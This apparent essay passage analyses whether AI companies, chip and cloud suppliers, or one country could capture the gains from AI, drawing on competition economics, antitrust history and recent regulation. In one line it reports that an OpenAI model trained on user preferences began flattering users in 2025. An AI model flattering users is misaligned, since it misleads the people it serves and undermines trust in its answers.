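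Someone also has to choose which shares to buy. Patel asked what would happen if the public owned Anthropic but a little-known robotics company took all the business. Buying shares in every listed company would reduce that risk but miss private firms, which may grow fastest. Even owning every AI developer might not be enough. Trammell and Patel note that most of the growth made possible by the railways went to people who traded the goods that trains carried, rather than to railway owners or engineers.

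## Whether a few AI companies would capture the gains

Whether AI developers do better than the railway owners did depends largely on how many of them sell the same thing. Suppose an insurer pays a clerk $200 a day, and a digital worker that does the job equally well costs $20 a day to run. If many companies sell digital workers, the companies undercut one another until the price is close to $20, and the insurer saves almost $180 a day. If only one company sells them, it can charge nearly $200 and keep almost the whole saving.

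A company that is merely ahead falls in between. Suppose the runner-up charges $20 a day for a digital worker whose mistakes cost the insurer another $20 a day. The leader can then charge up to $40. If the runner-up's model can't do the job at all, the leader can charge nearly $200. A lead is therefore worth most in jobs that only the best model can do, and it loses that value once a rival catches up.

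### The argument for concentration

The legal scholar Tejas Narechania argued in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022) that AI has features of a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several could. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, made a similar case about the most capable of the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. In symbols, a market is a natural monopoly if

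C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

where C is the cost of producing a given quantity. Training a model costs a great deal once, and answering each query then costs little. If training costs $1 billion and serving every customer costs $5 billion, one company can do it all for $6 billion. Two companies that each train a model need $7 billion.

Price competition can eventually leave only one or a few AI companies in the market. If two companies have identical models, they push the price down to the cost of running them, and neither earns back what it spent on training. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) compares AI with the online platforms of the early 2000s. Many companies entered those markets and lost money for years, until a shake-out left one or a few of them with monopoly profits.

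How many AI companies can survive depends on whether training bills or sales grow faster. Spending on compute for the largest models had grown about threefold a year for 15 years. Suppose that what customers pay, after running costs, covers the training bills of six companies. If those bills triple every year while the money available to pay them only doubles, it will cover four companies after one year and fewer than two after three. If the money quadruples every year instead, it will cover more companies each year. Korinek and Vipra thought it unclear which would happen.

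Newcomers also struggle to get chips and engineers. The best engineers want to work where there is plenty of compute, so a new company often has to pay a premium to hire them away from the leading companies.

Two kinds of feedback might widen an AI company's lead. A company with a popular model collects more data from users, which it can use to improve the model. And a company with better models can use them to build the next one faster. Korinek and Vipra argue that this second loop could keep widening the leader's advantage, as long as progress doesn't get harder too quickly.

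Their own paper shows how fast the market can change. When they wrote the first version in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was clearly ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 companies and labs had models that outperformed the original GPT-4.

### Why AI may not be a natural monopoly

Goldstein and Salib (2026) reply in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that training is cheap compared with the size of the market. They roughly guess that GPT-5 cost $1 billion to train and that OpenAI's models cost $5 billion to run, compared with more than $10 billion in revenue. With those figures, a second company raises the total cost of serving the market by only a sixth, and customers may gain far more than that from lower prices.

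This is still a natural monopoly by the formula above, since one company could serve the market at lower cost than two, but Goldstein and Salib show that the waste from duplication is small. They may underestimate it, because the $1 billion covers only one training run. A company that wants to stay at the frontier must also pay for failed experiments and for the next model, so its real fixed cost is closer to its whole yearly research budget.

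Goldstein and Salib's strongest point is that followers can catch up cheaply. The cost of training a model of a given ability halves about every eight months, so it falls to an eighth in two years. If the cost of laying track had fallen that fast, they argue, nobody would have worried much about railway monopolies. GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a better model, V3, for just over $5 million. That figure excludes the research behind V3, but Goldstein and Salib point out that others can now repeat the training without repeating the research.

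Followers also benefit because each improvement takes far more compute than the last. A model's error falls as a small power of the compute used to train it. If that power is 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the error by only about 11%, so a company with a tenth of the leader's budget can come close. But a small difference in error can determine whether a digital worker finishes a long job, and the leader can charge a lot for jobs that only its model finishes.

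On user data, Goldstein and Salib argue that developers now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This takes good practice problems and a lot of compute, neither of which requires a billion users. Training too heavily on what users like can even make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when one of its models began flattering users. Their argument was good when they wrote it, but it may not stay true. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) expects that companies with closed models could pull ahead by training directly on user feedback.

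Goldstein and Salib also note that customers have different tastes. Someone may prefer Claude for writing code and ChatGPT for mathematics, and pay for both. These differences make it harder for one company to take the whole market, though they also let each company charge its loyal customers somewhat more.

Newcomers have caught up with established AI companies. Google invented the design behind today's language models in 2017 and had more money and computers than almost anyone, yet OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it. Elon Musk's company xAI had one of the three highest-rated models 17 months after he founded it.

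Goldstein and Salib don't address automated research, which is now the best reason to expect concentration. If AI does most of the work of improving AI, a follower with weaker models has fewer good researchers as well as a worse product. When the followers they describe caught up cheaply, people still did most of the research at every company.

### The market in late 2026

Sales are concentrated, but OpenAI now has a serious rival. At the end of 2023, OpenAI's models, including Microsoft products that used them, accounted for 69% of spending on generative AI. Google had 7%, and Anthropic was too small to list separately. By March 2026, OpenAI's annualised revenue (the latest month's sales times twelve) had passed $25 billion, and Anthropic was catching up. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd put the two companies' combined figure at $100 billion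 in July.

A market with two big sellers can still be competitive if customers can easily switch to a third. Any cloud company can run an open-weight model and sell access to it, so the best evidence on whether customers could switch is how far these models lag behind the leaders. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on a combined index. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

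The lag grows each day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The lag also varies by test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the longer figure may be closer to what a customer would notice. Raschka's method excludes models that companies use internally before release, the ones that matter for automated research.

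The lag behind the leaders has shown no clear trend so far, though it should be growing if automated research were already increasing the leaders' advantage. Epoch AI put the average lag at three months in October 2025 and four months for the first part of 2026, while the gap in its index of abilities rose from about seven points to eight. But even a steady lag would be worth more to the leaders if progress sped up, because they would improve more in the same three months.

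Prices for any given level of AI ability have fallen steeply. According to Korinek and Vipra, OpenAI cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92% in the 20 months after GPT-4's release, and many observers thought that developers were barely covering their running costs. Goldstein and Salib report that OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for o3 and $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5, released in August 2025.

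The best models no longer look so cheap. In October 2026 Moonshot charged $2 per million input tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the same as OpenAI charged for GPT-6.1 Sol and half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, according to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. On the index he cites, Opus scored 58 and Kimi 55. Anthropic could therefore charge twice as much per token for a model that was slightly better, much like the leader in the insurance example. (Models use different numbers of tokens for the same job, so the difference in cost per job may be larger or smaller.)

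Interconnects describes the same pattern. Once an open model can do a task, the cost of that task drops sharply, but by then the best closed models can do something more valuable. Open models therefore limit what a leader can charge for old abilities but not for new ones. That limit depends on somebody continuing to give good models away. Meta could afford to because it earns its money from advertising, but a company that earns its money from selling AI may stop once training gets expensive enough.

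### Companies that buy AI

Cheap AI lowers prices for consumers only if the companies that use it compete. In *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026) found that between 2010 and 2018, the largest firm's share of sales grew faster in American industries where the share of job advertisements asking for AI skills grew faster. They found no such relationship from 2019 to 2025.

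Their explanation is that adopting AI has a fixed cost, which large firms can spread over more sales. When few firms use AI, cheaper AI mostly helps those large firms grow. Once it is cheap enough, smaller rivals adopt it too and win back customers. In their model, concentration begins to fall when about 15% of firms use AI. They put the American figure at about 18%, so concentration should now be falling.

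In the data, however, industries that hired more AI staff raised their profit margins (prices relative to costs) in both periods. In the model, this happens whenever AI gets cheaper, because firms that use it pass on only part of the saving to customers. The insurer with the digital clerk might therefore keep much of its $180.

### Usage fees, access fees and displaced workers

Most countries will buy much of their AI from abroad. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, model a country that imports all its AI from one supplier. Some of the country's industries (say, insurance and accounting) can use AI, and the others (say, restaurants and care homes) can't. Firms that adopt AI stop employing one group of workers, who crowd into the other industries, where their wages fall.

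The supplier can charge in two ways. A usage fee is a price for each unit of work, so it raises firms' costs and their prices. An access fee is a fixed charge for each firm, like a yearly licence, and it reduces how many firms can survive:

number of firms = customers' spending / (e × (other fixed costs + access fee))

Here e measures how readily customers switch from one firm to another. If each firm's other fixed costs are $64,000 a year and the supplier adds a $36,000 access fee, the same spending supports 36% fewer firms, so customers have less to choose from. Both fees also leave the country, so people there have less to spend.

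The supplier can't charge whatever it likes, because a firm could go back to employing people. A firm will use AI only if

usage fee ≤ M × (F / (F + access fee))^(1/(e − 1)) − S

where M is the cost of producing one unit without AI, F is the firm's other fixed costs and S is the cost per unit of the workers it still needs with AI. Suppose M is $100, S is $20, F is $64,000 and e is 3. With no access fee, the supplier can charge up to $80 a unit. With an access fee of $36,000, it can charge up to $60.

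A supplier could therefore still charge a $36,000 access fee if a government capped the usage fee at $60, or an $80 usage fee if it banned access fees. (The example holds wages fixed, but in the full model they change with the fees.) Athey and Scott Morton conclude that regulators would have to limit both fees. Competition between suppliers would also limit both.

In this model, AI can harm displaced workers twice, first by lowering their wages and then by raising prices. Suppose a clerk earned $100 a day, and AI pushes her into care work at $80. If AI is cheap and prices fall by 10%, her $80 buys what $89 used to, so she is 11% worse off. If the AI supplier then raises its fees until prices are back where they started, she is 20% worse off.

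In this model, each firm either uses AI or doesn't, so a moderate increase in AI fees raises prices without bringing back any clerks' jobs. A large enough increase would bring the jobs back, but the supplier would then lose its customers, so it keeps its fees just below that level. In standard models, firms use a little less of whatever gets more expensive, so even a moderate increase would give them a reason to hire some clerks again.

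The second harm is not inevitable. If care homes need a fixed mix of skilled nurses and former clerks working as carers, higher fees can push nurses out of the industries that use AI and raise the demand for carers. The United States also differs from the country in the model because much of the profit stays there, though it goes mainly to shareholders. The argument also assumes a single supplier. If firms could switch to an open model a few months behind the best one, neither fee could rise much above the value of a few months' lead.

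### Chips, energy and land

Goldstein and Salib describe a possible world in 2045 in which competition has kept AI companies' profits low. World output is about six times today's, and four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year, which together is about 6% of world output. Their profit margins are 1%, as in American grocery shops, so each makes $100 billion in profit. Together, the four would keep 0.06% of world output. With margins of 30%, they would keep 1.8%.

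Goldstein and Salib suggest that wealth might be more equal in such a world than it is today. But if the AI companies keep 1% of their revenue, the other 99%, nearly $40 trillion, goes mostly to whoever supplies computing and energy. Goldstein and Salib accept that a company elsewhere in the supply chain could capture the gains.

Suppose, in the insurance example, that AI companies compete fiercely, but the world has enough chips for only one million digital workers and there are ten million jobs worth $200 a day. The companies would bid up the price of chips until a digital worker cost nearly $200 a day to run. The insurer would save almost nothing and the AI companies would earn only ordinary profits, while the owners of chips would collect the $180.

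Something like this is already happening on a smaller scale. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, equal to about 40% of its and OpenAI's combined quarterly revenue, based on Todd's figure for July. Some of that money paid for research rather than serving customers, but the suppliers received it either way.

Those suppliers face less competition than AI developers do. In early 2024 one estimate gave Nvidia 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips, which do most AI computing. Nvidia depends on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which depends on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. TSMC and ASML also dominate their markets. Google, AMD and Intel are trying to take business from Nvidia, but Goldstein and Salib don't predict whether they will succeed.

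Cloud companies can gain no matter which AI company wins. By 2024 Microsoft had put nearly $14 billion into OpenAI, and both Amazon and Alphabet had invested in Anthropic. All three also rent out the computers that AI developers need. Korinek and Vipra warned that a cloud company with its own models could use an exclusive contract to squeeze an AI developer that relied on it, as OpenAI then relied on Microsoft.

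High chip prices attract new factories, so chip makers' gains could shrink within years. Power stations and grid connections often take longer to build, and the supply of land is fixed. If chips became plentiful, AI companies would bid against one another for electricity and sites near it. Even an AI model that anyone could download for free would then be expensive to run, and landlords and power companies would collect much of what its users paid.

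## What competition law can and cannot do

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust, lets governments stop a powerful company from shutting out its rivals, and courts have sometimes split such companies up. But American law does not punish a company for getting ahead by building a better product. A court will find it guilty of monopolisation only if it won or kept its position by excluding rivals, for instance through exclusive contracts. In the United States, if only one company's digital worker can do an insurer's claims work, that company can legally charge nearly the $200 a day that a clerk costs. In the European Union, a dominant company can also break the law by charging unfairly high prices, though regulators rarely bring such cases.

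### The tools

Bans on abusing a dominant position work case by case. Suppose the leading AI developer lets cloud companies sell its model only if they stop selling open-weight models. A court could strike down that condition, and an insurer could switch to a cheaper open-weight model for the jobs that model can do. The leader could still charge whatever it liked for jobs that only its own model can do.

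Authorities can also block a merger that would weaken competition, but many of the biggest deals in AI are partnerships, in which a cloud company buys a stake in a developer and sells it computing. The US Federal Trade Commission announced a staff report on these deals in 2025 (FTC 2025). In *Bryant et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), ChatGPT subscribers allege that Microsoft used its computing agreement with OpenAI to keep ChatGPT's prices high. The law professor Jonathan Barnett argues in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (2026) that such deals mostly help competition. He says they give young developers money and computers they could not otherwise get, and that most developers deal with several cloud companies at once.

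A duty to interoperate requires a company to make its product work with its rivals' products. A duty to give access would require a cloud company that has its own AI models to sell computing power to other developers on equal terms. American courts rarely order a monopolist to deal with its rivals, so a general duty of either kind would probably need a new US law.

Regulators could also set prices that cover costs and a fair return, as they do for many electricity companies, but AI's costs change too fast for this to work well. If a digital worker costs $20 a day to run, a cap of $25 a day leaves a $5 margin. If costs then fall tenfold in a year, as they were doing in early 2025, the same cap leaves a $23 margin a year later. The regulator would also have to cap both access fees and usage fees.

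A break-up could separate a company's cloud business from its AI business, or split an AI developer into competing firms. Splitting a developer would be easier in one way than splitting an oil company, because every successor could have a full copy of the model, while a refinery can go to only one. The successors would still have to divide the chips and engineers, so each would have fewer of both for building the next model.

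### Standard Oil, AT&T and Microsoft

| Case | From lawsuit to remedy | Remedy | What reduced the company's dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | 4½ years (1906–1911) | Split into 34 companies | Largely new oil fields and rivals, before the ruling |
| AT&T, first case | 7 years (1949–1956) | Free licences to its patents | Nothing at the time; it kept its telephone monopoly |
| AT&T, second case | 9 years (1974–1984) | Local telephone companies split off | The break-up in long-distance calls; mobile phones and cable in local ones |
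| Microsoft | 3½ years (1998–2001) | Limits on contracts and a duty to share technical information | Smartphones and the web; Windows stayed dominant on PCs |

Standard Oil once refined about 90% of America's oil. By the time the Supreme Court ordered its break-up, its share had fallen below two-thirds, as oil discoveries in Texas and elsewhere supplied new rivals. Shareholders received stock in all the successor companies, so at first the same people owned firms that were supposed to compete. The stock then rose sharply, which made John D. Rockefeller richer than before.

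Economists still disagree about whether breaking up Standard Oil helped. Robert Crandall, in *The Failure of Structural Remedies in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases* (2001), found little sign that it lowered prices or raised output. William Comanor and F. M. Scherer, in *Rewriting History* (1995), looked over a longer period and compared Standard Oil's successors with US Steel, which the courts left intact and which then lost market share for decades. The comparison favours break-ups, but it involves too few companies to prove much.

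In its first case against AT&T, the government wanted to split off the company's equipment maker. It settled for making AT&T license nearly 8,000 existing patents for free, including those on the transistor. Martin Watzinger and colleagues, in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020), found that the number of later inventions building on those patents rose by about 17%, mainly because of young and small companies. They found no increase in telecommunications, because AT&T could still keep rivals out of that market. Free access to a leading AI model might likewise do little for a new company that still had to rent computers from the model's owner.

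The 1984 break-up has the best record of the four remedies. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% to roughly half by the mid-1990s. Watzinger and Monika Schnitzer, in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (2022), found that American inventors' telecommunications patents rose by 19%, driven by companies unrelated to AT&T. Crandall agrees that competition increased but thinks a rule giving every long-distance company equal connections to local networks would have been enough.

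In the Microsoft case, a judge ordered the company split in two. An appeals court agreed that Microsoft had illegally protected Windows from competition, but cancelled the break-up. Under the settlement that followed, Microsoft had to let computer makers promote rival software and explain to other developers how their programs could communicate with Windows. *Software Development as an Antitrust Remedy* (2007), by William Page and Seldon Childers, found that this second duty had been extremely hard to carry out and had produced little competition. A decade after the settlement, Windows still ran on about nine in ten PCs, though by then many people were using phones instead. The lawsuit may also have made Microsoft more cautious about crushing young companies such as Google, but there is no way to test this.

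All these cases were slow compared with AI development. If the government had sued OpenAI the day ChatGPT came out, and the case had moved as fast as the one against Standard Oil, it would still be in court in December 2026.

### Enforcement on AI and cloud services

European regulators are trying to avoid such delays by setting rules in advance. On 8 December 2026 Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure became the first cloud services subject to the EU's Digital Markets Act, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* (2026). The Act sets rules for "gatekeepers", whose services many businesses need to reach their customers. The Commission can enforce those rules without first proving that a gatekeeper has abused its position.

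A service normally qualifies for designation under the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) if it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU, and if its owner is large enough. Cloud companies had escaped designation because they sell mainly through contracts with other companies, which makes individual users hard to count (Kirkwood, 2026, *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*). The European Commission instead used its power to designate a service after investigating its market position. It found that AWS and Azure had held strong positions for nearly two decades, that customers had trouble leaving because the clouds use proprietary technology, and that heavy investment in AI was reinforcing both problems. The investigation took just over a year.

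Amazon and Microsoft have six months to comply, and the Commission can fine gatekeepers up to 10% of their worldwide sales. Two of the Act's rules clearly fit cloud services. A gatekeeper must not stop users from switching between programs offered through its service, so it may have to offer its computing separately from its own software, perhaps including AI. It must also let users transfer their data continuously and in real time. An insurer running digital workers on Azure could move its records to a cheaper cloud without interrupting their work.

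Neither rule limits the price of computing. While chips are scarce, an insurer that is free to switch clouds may find the others just as expensive. Kirkwood adds that few of the Act's other rules were written with cloud services in mind, and the Commission is still investigating whether the Act suits them. Faisal (2026) reports in *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* that Amazon says it will appeal, while Microsoft objects that the Commission left out Google Cloud. Google has about 14% of the world market, AWS 28% and Azure 21%.

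Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has so far relied on voluntary promises from the two cloud companies. Its inquiry ended in July 2025 with a recommendation to consider binding rules for both, according to its *Cloud services market investigation*. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) puts each company's share of British cloud spending at up to 40%. It also reports that in March 2026 the companies promised to give customers who switch at least 180 days to move their data without the usual transfer fees, and to connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's. In October the CMA concluded that they could do more, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026).

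The CMA also expects AI coding agents to reduce the work of moving software from one cloud provider to another. Digital workers could therefore make it easier for customers to leave the companies whose computers those workers run on.

The CMA is going further with Microsoft's business software. It found that Microsoft charged Amazon and Google much more for some key programs than it charged its own Azure customers, which made the programs more expensive to use on rival clouds. In October it proposed giving Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let the CMA impose binding rules. It must decide by 13 February 2027, according to its *Proposed decision* (2026). The decision could affect who can sell digital office workers. Even a cheap, capable digital clerk from a rival is little use to an insurer if it can't work properly with the insurer's Microsoft documents and email.

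The United States has no equivalent of the Digital Markets Act. According to *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026), the Federal Trade Commission is reportedly investigating the chip designer Arm, and the Justice Department is looking into Nvidia's $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face, a leading site for sharing open-weight models. Such models can reduce users' dependence on one company's model, but if Nvidia steered the site's users toward its own chips, they would depend more on its hardware. European merger rules might not cover the deal, because Hugging Face's yearly revenue is only about $150 million.

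The Justice Department won a lawsuit against Google over its search engine, and the outcome also affects AI. In September 2025, almost five years after the department sued, a judge barred Google from making exclusive distribution deals for its search engine or its Gemini AI app, but refused to make it sell the Chrome browser. Companies can also sue one another. Elon Musk's xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that Apple favoured ChatGPT in its app store (Fortune, 2025).

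### When competitors agree to slow down

Competition law can also discourage AI companies from cooperating on safety. Two AI companies that agree to delay a dangerous model may have a much better reason than an oil cartel that agrees to pump less, but they are also restricting supply.

In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). To win, the subscribers would have to show that the companies agreed with one another. Executives can hold the same opinion without an agreement, and each company may slow down on its own.

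If there were an agreement, safety would be a weak defence. In 1978 American engineers defended their profession's ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument and held that only Congress could decide that competition was bad for the public. But competitors may jointly ask Congress for a law that slows everyone down, because American courts protect joint lobbying.

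Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could talk to each other about safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that safety work need not wait for one. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only ones that were already public. The International Center for Law & Economics cites this as a case where legal uncertainty may have held companies back, though the two companies may simply have wanted to keep unreleased models secret from a competitor.

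American regulators have withdrawn their guidelines on when competitors may work together, and in February 2026 they asked the public what should replace them (Mercatus Center response). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) asked for "safe harbors", kinds of safety and cybersecurity cooperation that regulators promise not to challenge. Lawfare suggested that Congress could copy an existing exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance (*AI & Antitrust*, November 2026).

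Guidance is probably enough for sharing test results and warnings about dangerous behaviour, because this sharing has little effect on prices. Agreements about when to release models or how capable to make them need more supervision, because companies could also profit from them. If all the leading developers delayed their next models by six months, they could put off some spending while still selling their current ones.

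The best open-weight model is only about three months behind, so its developer might catch up during such a delay. The leaders would then have both a safety reason and a commercial reason to hold smaller rivals to the same limits. A government could set the limits itself, after hearing from companies that the limits would hurt.

### Whether to act early

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) urge governments to act before the leading companies become harder to challenge. They argue that antitrust cases take years, deal with one practice at a time, and have become harder to win as courts have narrowed the law. They would separate lines of business, such as cloud computing and AI models, from each other, require equal access, and sometimes regulate prices. They also propose public options, such as a government cloud that competes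 with private ones. In *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, Sitaraman warns that powerful firms may use their influence to stop governments from regulating them or redistributing their profits.

In Athey and Scott Morton's model of imported AI, a supplier with market power can raise prices for workers whose wages AI has already lowered, which gives an economic reason to act. Bologa quotes Gail Slater, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who worries that a dominant cloud company could favour its own AI with lower prices or better access to computing.

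Goldstein and Salib think the best remedy for market power in AI models may be "nothing, at least for now". High profits reward companies for making better models, so capping those profits could leave customers with worse and more expensive AI later. They base this argument on the work of Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics. But Aghion and Howitt, with three colleagues, found in *Competition and Innovation* (2005) that innovation among British companies was highest at moderate levels of competition. A monopolist has little reason to replace its own product, while a company in a very competitive market may earn too little from a new one. AI developers still have strong rivals and are improving their models quickly, so the case for capping their prices now is weak.

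Barnett argues that regulators often mistake a temporary lead for a lasting one. Nokia and BlackBerry looked unbeatable in mobile phones until Apple and Google overtook them within a few years. The warning is fair, but he has picked markets where the leader lost its position. AWS and Azure have lasted nearly two decades, and Windows has led on PCs for longer.

The two sides are partly discussing different markets. Goldstein and Salib limit their argument to AI models, where followers have caught up quickly. Narechania and Sitaraman's strongest evidence concerns chips and cloud computing, where a few suppliers have dominated for years. An open-weight model doesn't give customers another source of computing. Regulators therefore have good reason to start with equal access and easier switching in cloud computing, as Europe has, and to leave the prices of AI models alone while followers stay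 close.

Automated research would change that advice. If it let one developer pull steadily ahead of the others, the lead might be too large to undo by the time a lawsuit ended, and American law might offer no remedy for a lead earned that way.

### Lower prices without a larger labour share

Even very effective competition policy would do little for labour's share of income once digital workers did most jobs. If a company's costs include capital as well as labour, and income is what remains after paying for materials,

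labour's share of income = labour's share of costs / (price / cost)

Suppose a company spends $60 on wages and $40 on capital to make something it sells for $125. Labour's share of revenue is 48%. If competition brings the price down to $100, the share rises to 60%, so competition can help workers a lot while companies still need them. Now suppose digital workers have cut the wage bill to $10 and raised capital costs to $90. The same fall in price raises labour's share only from 8% to 10%.

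People gain more as customers. When prices fall by 20%, the same wage, pension or government payment buys 25% more. But a clerk who has lost her job and has no other income gains nothing.

Competition also spreads profits among more companies, but not necessarily among more people. The wealthiest tenth of American households own most shares, so most of what one company loses to another stays within that group. Rockefeller similarly kept his fortune when the courts broke up his company. To get some of those profits to people without capital, governments would still have to tax the profits or give those people shares.

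## Could one country or company outgrow the rest of the world?

A government can tax or break up a company only while it is stronger than the company, and countries can agree on a common tax only while none of them is strong enough to ignore the others. That could change if one country or company came to produce most of the world's output. The United States, which has the largest economy, produces about a quarter of it today. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson works out how a leading country might increase its share from that level to more than 99% without attacking anyone. He calls his conclusions tentative, and they depend on a kind of growth that no modern economy has had.

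### How a lead could widen

Rich economies have long grown roughly exponentially, which means by about the same percentage each year. The American economy is about eight times as large as Britain's. If both grow by 2% a year, it will still be eight times as large in a century.

Digital workers could make growth superexponential, meaning that the percentage itself keeps rising. A country can already spend its output on more machines, but it can't build more people to run them. Once machines can do all the work, including physical work, it can spend its output on more digital workers and robots, which produce more output and also invent better robots. Davidson describes such an economy with

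Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is its starting size, t is the number of years that have passed and k is a constant. At any moment the growth rate is k times the size of the economy, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

Suppose k is 0.1 and two economies start at sizes 2 and 1, growing at 20% and 10% a year. After four years their sizes are 10 and about 1.7. The larger one is now growing at 100% a year and the smaller at 17%, and the larger one's share of their combined output has risen from 67% to 86%. Less than a year later it reaches 98%. After exactly five years the formula gives the larger economy infinite output, so a shortage of energy or materials, or the limits of technology, must slow it before then. Davidson's argument needs only that growth keep accelerating long enough for the leader to get far ahead.

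The smaller economy in this example follows the same path as the larger one, five years later. The delay stays the same, but it matters more and more as growth speeds up:

leader's output / follower's output = 2^(delay / time that output takes to double)

Suppose the leader starts 50% larger than the follower. At today's growth of about 3% a year, the follower is 14 years behind. If growth speeds up until output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead is worth seven doublings, and the leader becomes 128 times as large as the follower. At the 13% a year of Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, the same lead makes it only about 5.5 times as large.

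A short delay matters only if growth is extremely fast. The best open-weight model is about three months behind the best closed one. If a whole economy were three months behind an otherwise identical rival, and output doubled every year, the rival would be 19% larger. For the rival to be 100 times as large, output would have to double every two weeks. Most economists doubt that AI will speed up growth much, as Davidson acknowledges.

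### Trade and foreign suppliers

The two economies in the example don't trade, but countries that do trade grow together, somewhat like a single economy. If the United States, with 25% of world output, stopped trading, the other countries could form a bloc with 75% and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a leader needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world. A country with a quarter could hardly reach half by bargaining, because it would lose more than the other side if trade stopped.

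He thinks AI itself might raise the United States' share of world output above half. Britain's share rose about eightfold as it industrialized, and a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. If China led in AI instead, the same calculation would give it two-thirds.

A group of allies might already outproduce the rest of the world. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5% of world output. That is a very thin majority, though he leaves out South Korea and some other allies. Without Australia the share would be 49%, so the coalition would have to keep almost every member happy.

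No country makes everything it needs, either. American AI runs on chips that depend on Taiwanese factories and Dutch lithography machines. Davidson imagines that trade stops and output everywhere falls to a third of its old level. The leader would still have more than half of what remained, and if its output doubled every year, it would regain its old level in 19 months. It could also end trade gradually, or threaten to end it to get better terms.

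Assuming that both sides lose the same share of their output favours the leader. Suppose the leader produces 60 and everyone else together produces 40. If the leader loses two-thirds of its output and the others lose half, both sides are left with 20 and the lead is gone. An economy of digital workers might well lose a larger share than the others, because a chip shortage would also leave it short of workers.

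### Copying the leader

The objection Davidson finds most convincing is that followers can copy technology that a leader has to invent. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting existing technology. AI methods spread easily too. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, the company published a graph showing how much the extra computing helped. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made such models much easier to reproduce. Anyone who buys access to a model can also train another model on its answers, a technique called distillation, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to learn how it works.

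To stop this, a government would have to forbid its own companies to make profitable sales. Suppose an American firm sells a new kind of robot to a German manufacturer. Both companies gain, and engineers outside America learn something about how to build one. The American firm has no reason to care what those engineers learn, so it will keep selling unless its government intervenes. Davidson doubts that many Americans would want to make themselves and other democracies poorer just to have a larger share of a smaller world economy.

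He also expects much of the new machinery to be outside the leading country from the start, because most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside the United States. For example, an American AI company could earn a great deal by showing German workers how to build robots in their existing factories. Those robots would be in Germany and would build more robots there. If several AI companies competed for the work, the German manufacturers might keep most of the gains, while an AI company without competitors could keep most of them itself. In both cases the robots' output would count as Germany's, and Germany could tax it.

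Commenters on the essay replied that automated research would leak much less than research by people. Engineers who know how a leading model works change jobs, talk to friends and occasionally spy. If AI did the research inside a data centre, there might be nobody to hire away or bribe. Copying by people at today's pace would also be too slow to matter. If research ran 100 times as fast as now and a rival took six months to copy a new machine, the copy would be as outdated as a 50-year-old machine is today.

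Davidson answered that the rival would have AI too, and that copying a finished machine should be easier for its digital engineers than inventing it was for the leader's. He accepted that there would be less spying, but thought companies reveal more through what they sell and publish than they lose to spies.

Who is right depends on which AI the followers can use. If German companies could rent the leader's best models, or download something nearly as good, they could copy almost as fast as the leader invented. If the leader kept its best models to itself, those companies would have to do their copying with weaker ones. The commenters are probably right about secrets that never leave the data centre, such as how to train the next model, but their argument is weaker for machines that the leader wants to sell.

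### Whether the winners would split

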